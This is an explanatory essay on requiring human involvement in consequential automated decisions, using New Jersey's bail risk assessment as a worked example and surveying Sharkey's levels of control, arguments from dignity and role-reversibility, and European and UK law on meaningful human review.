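# Requiring a human in consequential automated decisions, and whether the human can really check them

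## How machines and people share a decision

Courts, welfare agencies, employers and insurers use computer systems to score people, recommend what should happen to them and, more recently, draft decisions about them. A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as detention, the loss of a benefit or dismissal. Many laws require some human involvement in such decisions, on the reasoning that a person can correct the machine's mistakes. Whether the person can do so depends a good deal on how much is still undecided when they become involved, and on what they know. Bail is a useful example because some American states publish the rules that turn a defendant's record into advice for a judge.

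### One defendant, from arrest to ruling

Suppose police in New Jersey arrest a 30-year-old man for a serious theft. He has one misdemeanor conviction and another charge pending, and he missed one court date last year. The police obtain a warrant rather than a summons, so he goes to jail instead of home, and a judge must normally rule on his release within 48 hours.

Before a defendant reaches the judge, court staff run his record through the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that produces risk scores, which are numbers or categories that predict events such as a failure to appear in court. The PSA uses nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, criminal history and past attendance at court. Researchers built it from about 750,000 past cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the tool. The New Jersey Judiciary counted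 54,633 of these assessments in 2024, according to its report on 2022 to 2024.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) assigns fixed points to each factor. For risk of failing to appear, the man gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed court date, a total of 4 out of 7. For risk of new criminal activity, he gets three points for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date, a total of 5 out of 13. If he had been 22, his age would have added two more. The tool converts each total to a scale from 1 to 6, and he scores 4 on both. A separate calculation can flag a risk of violence, but he has too few points to trigger it.

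These numbers reflect how people with similar records behaved after release. Of the defendants New Jersey released in 2023, 10.9 percent of those with the lowest score for new criminal activity were charged with another offense before their cases ended or the tracking period ran out, compared with 66.2 percent of those with the highest score. The score therefore sorts people into groups with very different rates, but about a third of the highest-scoring group faced no new charge. The score also predicts something narrower than "danger". APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines new criminal activity as a new arrest, including one by citation or summons. The tool has no information about why this man missed court, but a judge may learn that, along with the strength of the evidence and whether he has a job and somewhere to live.

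In New Jersey, a second set of rules, the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), determines the recommendation. Several of its twelve steps depend only on the charge. A murder charge, for example, leads to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. This man's theft charge triggers none of those steps, so staff look up his two scores on a grid and find release with monitoring at level 2, which means one phone call and one face-to-face meeting a month. If police had also charged him with carrying a handgun without a permit, the framework would have moved him up to level 3, with both kinds of contact every other week, even though neither of his scores would have changed.

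So the advice that reaches the judge is partly a prediction and partly a policy about which charges deserve caution. Other places can reasonably choose a different policy. APPR (2022) tells courts that their grid should never include detention, whereas New Jersey's grid has cells that advise against release. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law* reports on a 2024 event where Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar and philosopher, said that translating law into code involves value choices and that judges don't make them.

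At the hearing, the prosecution and the defense both see the assessment and argue from it or against it. The judge can release the defendant on lighter or heavier conditions than the framework suggests, but can detain him only if the prosecutor asks, as the New Jersey Judiciary told state legislators in 2026. A human decision that departs from the machine's output is called an override, and New Jersey law requires a judge who overrides the recommendation to explain why. A New Jersey Judiciary brochure lists as a myth the claim that an algorithm has replaced judges.

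### Four ways to divide the work

New Jersey's arrangement is one of four that recur across courts, welfare offices and workplaces. The same man's case can illustrate all of them.

**The machine decides alone.** If the framework's output were itself the order, no one would look at his case. People could change only the points, the grid and the list of charges, and only before his arrest or after his case was decided. Kentucky comes fairly close to this for lenient decisions. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* describes a protocol under which staff release low- to moderate-risk people on certain lesser charges without contacting a judge. A court employee still handles the file but applies fixed criteria, and *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) notes that this has been mandatory since 2017. *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* (Christopher, Rowe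 and Sturtevant, 2024) puts such releases at about 18 percent of district court cases in which custody ended during the two years to June 2024. The protocol cannot be used to hold people, and anyone who fails the criteria goes to a judge.

**The machine advises and a person decides.** A judge advised by a risk tool can change the whole outcome and bring in facts that the tool lacks. How much of this power the judge can use depends on the setting. A New Jersey judge hears lawyers from both sides. In Kentucky, by Darcy's account, staff call a judge within 24 hours of booking and supply the police citation, the risk scores with a recommendation, and the criminal history. A judge who relies on that call has the same authority but less information to check the score against. Smuha warned against worrying only about systems that issue final decisions, because a support tool can also change how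 a case ends.

**The machine drafts and a person signs.** Now suppose software writes the release order, including findings, reasons and conditions, and leaves a line for the judge's signature. The judge can rewrite any of it or refuse to sign, and so formally has the same power as when the software only advises. In practice, a judge who has only a score must still write an explanation, and may discover while writing it that it does not hold together. A draft already contains the explanation. If it omits a letter from the man's employer, the judge will find the omission only by going back to the file.

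**The machine decides and a person reviews on appeal.** The order takes effect at once, and the man can ask for a human review afterwards. The reviewer can reverse the order and correct the record, but cannot give back nights already spent in jail. The reviewer sees only the cases that people bring, which leaves out anyone who does not know they can complain or cannot face doing so. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* observes that European law gives people a right to human intervention of this sort without guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

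### In the loop, on the loop, and overseeing nothing

Writers use "human in the loop" for several of these arrangements, which causes much confusion. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the phrase broadly, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They warn that this definition is itself misleading, since people affect these systems in many other ways. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a narrower test based on whether the decision needs the person in order to happen.

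For Baum and Laux, a human is in the loop when the decision cannot take effect until that person has acted on it. A judge who must rule after seeing a score is in the loop, and so is a judge who must sign a draft. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by default and the person watches and can step in. If release orders went out automatically at five o'clock unless a duty judge stopped them, that judge would be on the loop. Baum and Laux point out that an older, widely used scale of automation treats "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" as neighbouring levels, even though the human's role differs in kind between them. Review on appeal fits neither term well. The machine acts by default, as it does with a human on the loop, but no one is watching, and any correction comes after the order has taken effect.

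Neither label implies that the person does the job well. Suppose a judge receives eighty draft orders late in the afternoon, has no access to the records behind them, and signs them all. The judge is fully in the loop on the definition just given, because no order would issue without a signature. Yet the judge would also have signed a draft that rested on another man's criminal record. Oversight depends on whether the person would have stopped or corrected a bad output. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who only clicks "approve" does not qualify. A well-prepared watcher on the loop may protect people better than a hurried signatory in it, and is still doing useful work when leaving a sound decision alone.

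The eighty signatures are an example of nominal review, or rubber-stamping, in which a person approves outputs without the time, information, authority or will to change them. A high volume of cases is a common cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form of control, and as one that decays into rubber-stamping when many cases must pass through. Automation bias, a different problem, is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for contrary evidence, because a machine produced it. It can affect even a reviewer with plenty of time and the complete file. Finding out how common it is among real reviewers takes experiments. Agreement with the machine does not prove either fault, since a judge who thinks a case through may well reach the same conclusion as the software.

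Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who reasons separately from the machine, weighing a risk score alongside independent legal judgment. The example describes how the arrangement should work, but does not show whether judges who see such scores every day keep forming their own views. Baum and Laux acknowledge that long exposure to a predictive model can change how a person perceives risk. They also note a conflict of roles, because someone who must act for the process to run is part of it and may lack the distance needed to oversee it.

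One response is to move some of the checking away from the person deciding each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at patterns across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. An analyst with a year of outcomes might notice that a risk-assessment tool overstates risk for people with old convictions, which a judge who sees one defendant at a time could not. Institutional oversight is the broader term for checks by an organisation or the public on whether and how a system is used.

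### Whether a person ought to decide, and whether a person can check

Arguments about human involvement often fail to separate whether a human should make the decision from whether a human can check what the machine has done. These two questions need different kinds of answer.

Even if the PSA predicted this man's behaviour better than any judge could, someone might still hold that the state should not jail a person unless another person has considered the case and will stand behind the result. Smuha touched on this when she suggested that we can feel comfortable with rulings that go against our own opinions because a person made them. Error rates do not refute that view, because it concerns what people owe one another. But even if everyone agreed that a judge ought to decide, the judge might not be able to tell from a one-page report that the "pending" charge was dropped last week. According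 to Gaube and colleagues, intervention depends on the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. Whether a given judge has both is a factual question that moral argument cannot answer.

If people cannot catch the machine's errors, a requirement meant only to catch errors loses its point, but one based on respect for the defendant may still be justified. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The person's presence can then make matters worse, because others become less careful.

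### What a human check is for

How much a failed check matters therefore depends on its purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human may fill, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, bearing accountability and slowing the process down, and they urge lawmakers to state which they intend. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of human review as reassurance, cites a shorter list from the scholar Eggert, who finds problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility in the popular idea of "meaningful human control". Four aims account for most of the reasons to require a human in consequential decisions.

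Accuracy is the most familiar reason for involving a person. The person is there to catch wrong data, notice circumstances that the tool leaves out and correct bias. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives a clear example. A person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and the grid alone might attach almost no conditions to release. Checking for accuracy takes time, information that the machine did not have, and a reviewer who is right more often than wrong when they disagree with the machine, because a reviewer who is usually wrong would make decisions less accurate.

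Respecting the man's dignity is a different aim, which requires someone to listen to him and treat him as more than a row of factors. A judge could do this at a hearing without ever improving on the score. Signing a draft without reading it does nothing for his dignity, even if the draft is correct.

Responsibility requires a person who can answer for the outcome. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they have real authority over the decision and understand it well enough to have chosen otherwise. Without that authority and understanding, putting their name on the order does little more than identify someone to blame.

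The last aim is that the man should be able to contest the decision before someone with the power to change it. This depends less on the original judge than on what happens afterwards. He needs to know that a score played a part, see the factors behind it, and reach a reviewer who will look at the case afresh. An automated decision with prompt human review might give him that. If a judge signs a draft without recording any reasons of their own, the man could have very little to argue against.

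## The case for requiring a human to decide, and Noel Sharkey's version of it

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has argued for more than a decade that people must keep control of the most serious decisions. He also chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. He makes two arguments for human control. The first rests on the faults of present algorithms and would no longer apply if someone fixed them. The second, which comes from his work on weapons, would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

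### The moratorium and its condition

In December 2019 Sharkey told the *Guardian* that he wanted a moratorium on all algorithms that affect people's lives, including those used in decisions about job interviews, welfare, bail and prison. Webber's *Recruitment algorithms are ‘infected with biases’, AI expert warns* (2019) quotes his reason, which was that the algorithms did not work and had proved biased across the board. Computing's *AI expert calls for end to use of 'racially biased' algorithms* reports that he had long favoured light regulation but had come to think that "some innovations are well worth stifling". FEED magazine's *Fighting AI bias* (2020) quotes his proposal that developers be required to test these systems as rigorously as new drugs, on millions of people or at least hundreds of thousands, until the results showed no major inbuilt bias.

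Sharkey's essay *Algorithmic Injustice*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, explains the faults he has in mind. Training data preserve old attitudes, so systems associate "man" with "boss" and "woman" with "assistant". Machine learning also tends to discount unusual cases. Sharkey cites a Google demonstration in which a system that had seen mostly flat shoes classed high heels as "not shoes", and warns that in decisions about people the unusual cases may be members of minorities. No one has a general method for working out why a trained system reached a given result, because what it has learned is a large matrix of numbers.

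Not all of these complaints apply to New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment. Anyone can add up its points, so it is not opaque in Sharkey's sense. But it draws on criminal records, which partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest. The moratorium Sharkey called for therefore covered systems to which some of his reasons did not apply.

In the same essay, Sharkey calls for new binding human rights instruments to ensure that decisions with a significant impact on people's lives "are made by humans", but he says these instruments are necessary "until, and unless" someone can show that decision algorithms can be validated.

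### What would remain if an algorithm passed

If a sentencing program showed no major bias in a trial on a million defendants, the essay's reason for requiring a human would no longer apply to that program. The duty to test would remain, and the company would still have to show that it complies with equality law, but neither duty requires a judge.

It is less clear what should count as passing. A program could be free of bias between groups and still predict poorly for all of them. Drug trials also usually compare a new treatment with a placebo or an existing treatment, and the equivalent here is to compare the program with human judges. If judges are more biased than the program, a moratorium leaves defendants with the worse option, as advocates of automated decisions stress. Sharkey would probably respond by raising the burden of proof. He observes that companies insisted their in-house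 tests had gone well, that outside organisations then had to find the biases, and that heavy investment keeps a technology in use despite its failings. A single faulty program can also repeat its error in every court that buys it.

No one has clearly met Sharkey's condition for criminal justice. The Public Safety Assessment was built from 750,000 past cases, which is within the range he named, but building a tool from old records does not test what happens when courts use it. In their review of research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a literature so fragmented that it is difficult to assess what is known.

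The essay also leaves open what it means for a human to make a decision. The moratorium would have stopped New Jersey's courts from using their tool at all, but the essay's wording might allow the tool, since a judge still makes the ruling. Sharkey's writing on weapons is much more exact on this point.

### Control and responsibility without conditions

Sharkey (2013) wrote in *Ban the killer robots before it's too late*, an article for CNN, that "we just shouldn't grant machines the decision about who lives or dies." ICRAC's *Mission Statement* declares it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in conflict, and makes no exception for machines that pass a test. It requires at least one human being to be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision.

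In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that ICRAC has not endorsed, a member of the committee gives a reason for this. The member argues that if the main worry were that robots cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the sensible response would be to regulate them and deploy them slowly until the technology was good enough, so a permanent ban needs some other basis. The essay calls human control a new principle, which the committee declared without claiming to prove it from any body of law or philosophy. That is candid, but it gives readers who do not already share the conviction little reason to adopt it.

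Sharkey and Brehm (2014) argue in *Losing control of our humanity* that even if machines became better at recognising targets, they still could not assess whether a target is legitimate or an attack permissible, because that depends on context and people tend to assess it case by case. A similar problem arises in court, where even a perfect forecast of whether a thief will steal again would not determine how much punishment the theft deserves. Lawmakers could write their answer to that question into software, much as New Jersey wrote a list of serious charges into its bail framework. They would then have made the value choice, but in advance and without knowing anything about the defendant.

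Responsibility raises a similar problem. Sharkey (2019) considers it difficult, if not impossible, to allocate responsibility when a robot kills the wrong people. Others think a person can answer for such a system without being present at each decision. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that militaries can permissibly use some weapons with no human in or on the loop. The ICRAC member's essay raises the possibility that a commander who knows a weapon's limits could accept responsibility for the risk of using it. A court administrator might likewise answer for a sentencing program, though he or she would never have considered the individual case.

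The case for an absolute rule is weaker for court decisions about prison than for decisions to kill. In *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a 2018 post for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Sharkey himself points out that people can at least potentially get an unjust civil decision reversed, whereas no one can reverse a death. Even so, a successful appeal cannot give back years already served. The ICRAC principle also concerns force, and releasing someone involves none, so a person could consistently accept Kentucky's rule-based releases and still object to automatic detention.

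### Five levels of control, applied to a sentence

In his book chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016), Sharkey proposed that militaries combine the strengths of humans and computers, and that they describe weapons by their level of human supervision to make clearer who is responsible. He turned this into a short guide, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), for the states discussing such weapons under a United Nations convention.

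The guide starts from a distinction in psychology between automatic reasoning, which is fast and suits routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, and deliberative reasoning, which is slow and takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and Sharkey lists four ways it goes wrong: it suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, favours whatever someone has suggested, and ignores evidence that is missing. A man firing a rifle may look like an enemy until someone looks around and sees the wolf attacking his goats. A judge who sees a missed court date beside a high score could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that the defendant fled, without asking where he was that day.

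Sharkey then sets out five levels of control. The sentencing column below applies them to the New Jersey defendant, supposing a court has now convicted him of the theft.

| Level | Weapons | Sentencing | Sharkey's verdict for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The judge hears the case and works out a sentence with no suggestion from software | The ideal |
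| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Software lists several sentences and the judge chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Software proposes one sentence and the judge must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The proposed sentence takes effect at five o'clock unless the judge stops it | Unacceptable |
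| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Software passes sentence | Unacceptable |

At level 2 the software might offer probation, six months in jail or two years in prison. The judge would have to consider whether each option is lawful and fair, and whether the list omits the right sentence, perhaps drug treatment. Sharkey warns especially against ranked lists, because people tend to take the top item.

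Sharkey rejects level 3 even though it keeps a human fully in the loop, as when a judge must approve each sentence. He relies on an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. Level 4 adds time pressure, which Sharkey blames for the Patriot missile system shooting down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. Level 4 also reverses the presumption in the laws of war in favour of protecting civilians. The attack goes ahead if no one acts, just as a defendant would go to prison if the judge did nothing.

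This evidence comes from people supervising missiles and does not apply directly to judges. A judge may have weeks before sentencing, and hears from a defense lawyer whose job is to challenge the prosecution and, if necessary, the software. A missile operator has no such help. Approving a proposed sentence may therefore be safer than approving a proposed strike, but studies of judges are needed to show how much safer.

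New Jersey's bail hearings fall between Sharkey's levels. The judge receives a single recommendation, as at level 3, but can order something else. Sharkey would probably dislike the rule that judges must explain their overrides, because it makes agreeing with the recommendation less work than overriding it.

The guide closes with five conditions that a commander must meet for control to be meaningful. Each has a fairly natural equivalent for a sentencing judge:

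- **Full awareness of the situation at the time.** The judge has read the file and heard from the defendant.
- **The ability to notice and react to changes since the planning stage.** If he has repaid the victim since staff prepared the report, the judge learns of it and can change the sentence.
- **Active mental participation.** The judge works out the reasons for the sentence and does more than look over someone else's.
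- **Enough time to deliberate.** This includes time to consider whether prison is necessary and what it would do to other people, such as a child who depends on him.
- **A means of stopping quickly.** A court can suspend the sentence if a mistake comes to light.

The hurried judge with eighty draft orders fails to meet at least the first, third and fourth conditions. Sharkey calls the five conditions necessary but not sufficient, and he is right, because a prejudiced judge could meet them all.

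His requirement is much stricter than a rule that a human must sign. An early response from the Oxford Uehiro Centre doubted that institutions would honour it, because human decisions are slow and armies would press operators to grant permission quickly. Operators would have to either break the rules or be insubordinate by hesitating. Soldiers could end up responsible for actions that were not really their own. A judge with many cases to hear faces a milder form of the same pressure. Under Sharkey's conditions, a decision rushed in this way counts as a failure of control, but the conditions don't give the operator or the judge more time.

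Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest applying the levels more flexibly, with the law setting the required level according to the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks. A sentencing law on this model could require level 1 for prison and allow level 3 for a small fine. This seems more workable than one rule for every case, although legislators would have to decide what counts as small, since a fine that one person barely notices may leave another unable to pay the rent.

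### Weizenbaum on judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a German-American computer scientist, had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. He wrote ELIZA, an early conversation program, and was disturbed when people attributed human qualities to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but held that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom. On this view, a program that correctly calculated the usual sentence for a theft would have done only part of a judge's work.

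Critics can fairly ask how Weizenbaum could know that this will "always" be true. Many human officials show little compassion, and software can now write to a defendant in very sympathetic terms. Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA partly answers the point about software. People saw understanding in a simple program that had none, so kind words are weak evidence of compassion, whether they come from software or a judge. His argument does more to explain what a good judge contributes than to show that every human judge contributes it.

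### Judges who could themselves be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judgment that would still hold if machines became better at judging. They expect the claim that people catch errors which machines miss to "wear thin" as technology improves. They propose role-reversibility instead, the idea that in a democracy the people who make decisions should also be people whom such decisions could affect. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be the defendant, and decides with that in mind, whereas software has no liberty to lose. They add, half in jest, that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

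In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this to mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, describes mercy as undeserved by definition and as something legal rules cannot fully explain. A programmer could instruct software to reduce sentences for seriously ill defendants, but that rule would give them a claim to the reduction, so it would no longer quite be mercy. According to the lecture summary, mercy will be "far harder to automate", which is a weaker claim than the article's.

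Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. If the worry is callousness, for example, a legislature might set humane limits on sentences and check that the software observes them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that reversibility, as they present it, is a deontic reason, one that holds whatever the results. The disagreement is then about whether equality between judge and judged has value in itself, which tests of sentencing software could not resolve.

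Some who value equality draw the opposite conclusion. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated systems can make people freer and more equal by removing the discretion that lets one person dominate another. This objection applies to mercy, because a judge who can grant it without stating a reason can also withhold it for a bad one. But automation still leaves some people with power over others. In New Jersey, people chose which charges lead to a recommendation against release, and a defendant can argue with a judge more easily than with them.

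### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separated two questions about autonomous weapons (Heyns, 2017). The first, "can they do it?", is whether machines can follow the laws of war. He links the second, "should they do it?", to the rights to life and dignity. The second question can also be asked about courts. A defendant who pleads for leniency is asking for another person's understanding, and the plea makes sense only if the listener can be moved by it.

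One can object that wrongful imprisonment is a worse affront to dignity than a correct decision by a machine. Supporters of the argument may reply that they do not oppose accurate tools, provided that a person listens and decides. That removes much of the conflict, but if judges who depart from good advice imprison more people unnecessarily, those prisoners are harmed by a procedure meant to respect them. Anyone who relies on dignity has to say how much of that harm is acceptable, and the answer could reasonably differ between a prison term and a parking fine.

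### Lord Sumption on judging

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, combined several of these ideas in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he welcomes AI for managing the huge volume of material in complex fraud cases. But he argues that judges need to empathise with people and their failings, and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He therefore wants judges to check AI-generated material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy.

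Prejudice also gets into rulings through impressions and emotional responses. A judge may empathise most readily with defendants from a similar background. The usual safeguards, requiring judges to give reasons and letting higher courts correct them, work only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Sumption's tolerance of AI summaries raises a further problem, because a judge's impression of a case depends on what the summary includes. A judge who read only a summary would find it hard to meet Sharkey's first condition, full awareness of the situation.

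Sumption also predicts that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine than from a human, though attitudes could change as people grow used to automated decisions. Taken alone, this prediction is also a risky basis for requiring a judge, because the public would be just as reassured if it wrongly believed that a judge had considered each case. Sumption rules this out by insisting that courts be open about any use of AI.

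## The case for human review as a legal safeguard, and what the laws require

Sharkey and Sumption want a person to make the most serious decisions. Most lawmakers require less, and let organisations automate a consequential decision if a person is meaningfully involved before it takes effect or will look at it afterwards when someone asks.

Requiring human review is a compromise with practical advantages. A benefits office with thousands of claims can use software to sort them, and a claimant whose file contains a stranger's debts can still report the mistake to a person. Legislators can apply one rule to both loan scores and visa decisions without having to understand each system or decide whether it performs better than a human official. The idea is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person,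 and a European directive of 1995 gave people across the EU some protection from fully automated decisions.

Nearly all of these laws depend on the phrase "meaningful human involvement", or something close to it, which means that a person has real power to change the outcome. The laws differ on what this person must do and what happens if no one does it.

### Europe's right not to face a machine alone

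Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, covers automated decisions. It applies only if a decision about a person has legal or similarly significant effects, as an automatic refusal of credit does, and is solely automated. A decision is solely automated if an organisation makes it without meaningful human involvement.

If all three are true, the organisation may go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22 is worded as a right, but European regulators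 read it as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not object.

Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid these rules merely by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and a decision remains solely automated if staff routinely apply a machine's profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

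An official's authority and competence are fairly easy to document, mostly with a job description and a training certificate. Actual influence over decisions is harder to establish, because an official who often agrees with the software may still be checking its output. In 2023 the EU's highest court also extended the article, holding that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

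A parallel directive, rather than Article 22, governs police and criminal courts. It bars solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorises them and provides for at least human intervention.

The wording of Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten the article as a list of situations in which organisations may automate decisions. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several national governments also wanted to keep the existing structure, and *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the Council of the EU, the governments' negotiating body, offers a text that keeps it.

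The governments were still prepared to widen the exception for contracts. The 21 May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The prohibition would remain but stop fewer companies, since a bank, for example, would no longer have to explain why its staff could not assess a loan application.

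None of this is law yet, so the 2018 version of Article 22 still applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

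### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on what a system is for, so an organisation cannot usually escape them by adding a human reviewer. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is behaving oddly, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,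 and to support them.

These are duties to make oversight possible. A builder can meet Article 14 by supplying a clear display and a working override button, even if the official using the system never presses the button. The two articles also don't generally require a person to approve each decision. A benefits office could send refusals automatically while a trained employee watched and stepped in when needed, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". Article 22 of the GDPR might still treat each of those refusals as solely automated, so the office could comply with the AI Act and still breach the GDPR.

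Annex III has a separate entry for courts. A system is high-risk if a judge uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, from this category. It also states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". This is the closest the Act comes to Sumption's position, but a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. Courts that let judges use chatbots have written their own rules.

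The high-risk duties have not started. They were due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its builders and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

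The same regulation weakened a related duty. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 separately requires training for overseers, and the European Commission is to write guidelines on how that requirement and Article 14 work in practice.

### Britain's change from a ban to permission

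The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Article 22B restricts two kinds of automated decision. The more important restriction covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which require the person's explicit consent or a strong public-interest ground. An organisation can automate other significant decisions without fitting them into an exception, provided it supplies the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain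 human intervention and contest the outcome.

Article 22D lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could declare that rubber-stamping a benefit claim does not count, or that a quick signature is enough.

The Act uses other tests elsewhere. Police forces can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22C, ordinary claimants get only "human intervention", without the word "meaningful". A claimant could argue that Parliament intended a real review there too, but the police provision is clearer. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision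 could therefore avoid that label because an officer was able to step in, even if the officer never did.

Most of the detail on meaningful involvement comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), the human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

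The ICO expects a human to review every decision before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot-checks do not count, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement either. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the human did. This is probably its most useful demand, because a claimant has no other way of finding out.

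Checks across many cases can catch errors that no single reviewer would see, but under the ICO's test they do not make any individual refusal less automated. That position is more defensible if the law exists to give each person a hearing than if it exists to reduce mistakes.

How well a person can check an automated decision depends heavily on the task. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clock records that an employee has been late several times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which seems right, because the manager can check the record and ask the employee why they were late. A manager would have much less to check in a prediction that the employee will be unreliable next year, and the ICO warns that reviewers often find profiling difficult to explain or challenge.

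Some automated outcomes fall outside the rules. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO attributes the decision to the people who made that rule. A benefits office might make the same argument about software that rejects anyone with savings above a legal limit, but not about software that evaluates claimants by profiling. The ICO lists such an evaluation as a solely automated decision when no one is meaningfully involved.

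The ICO labels this guidance a draft and lists its latest update as 31 March 2026. It shows organisations how the regulator reads the Act, but the five criteria are not in the Act and could still change.

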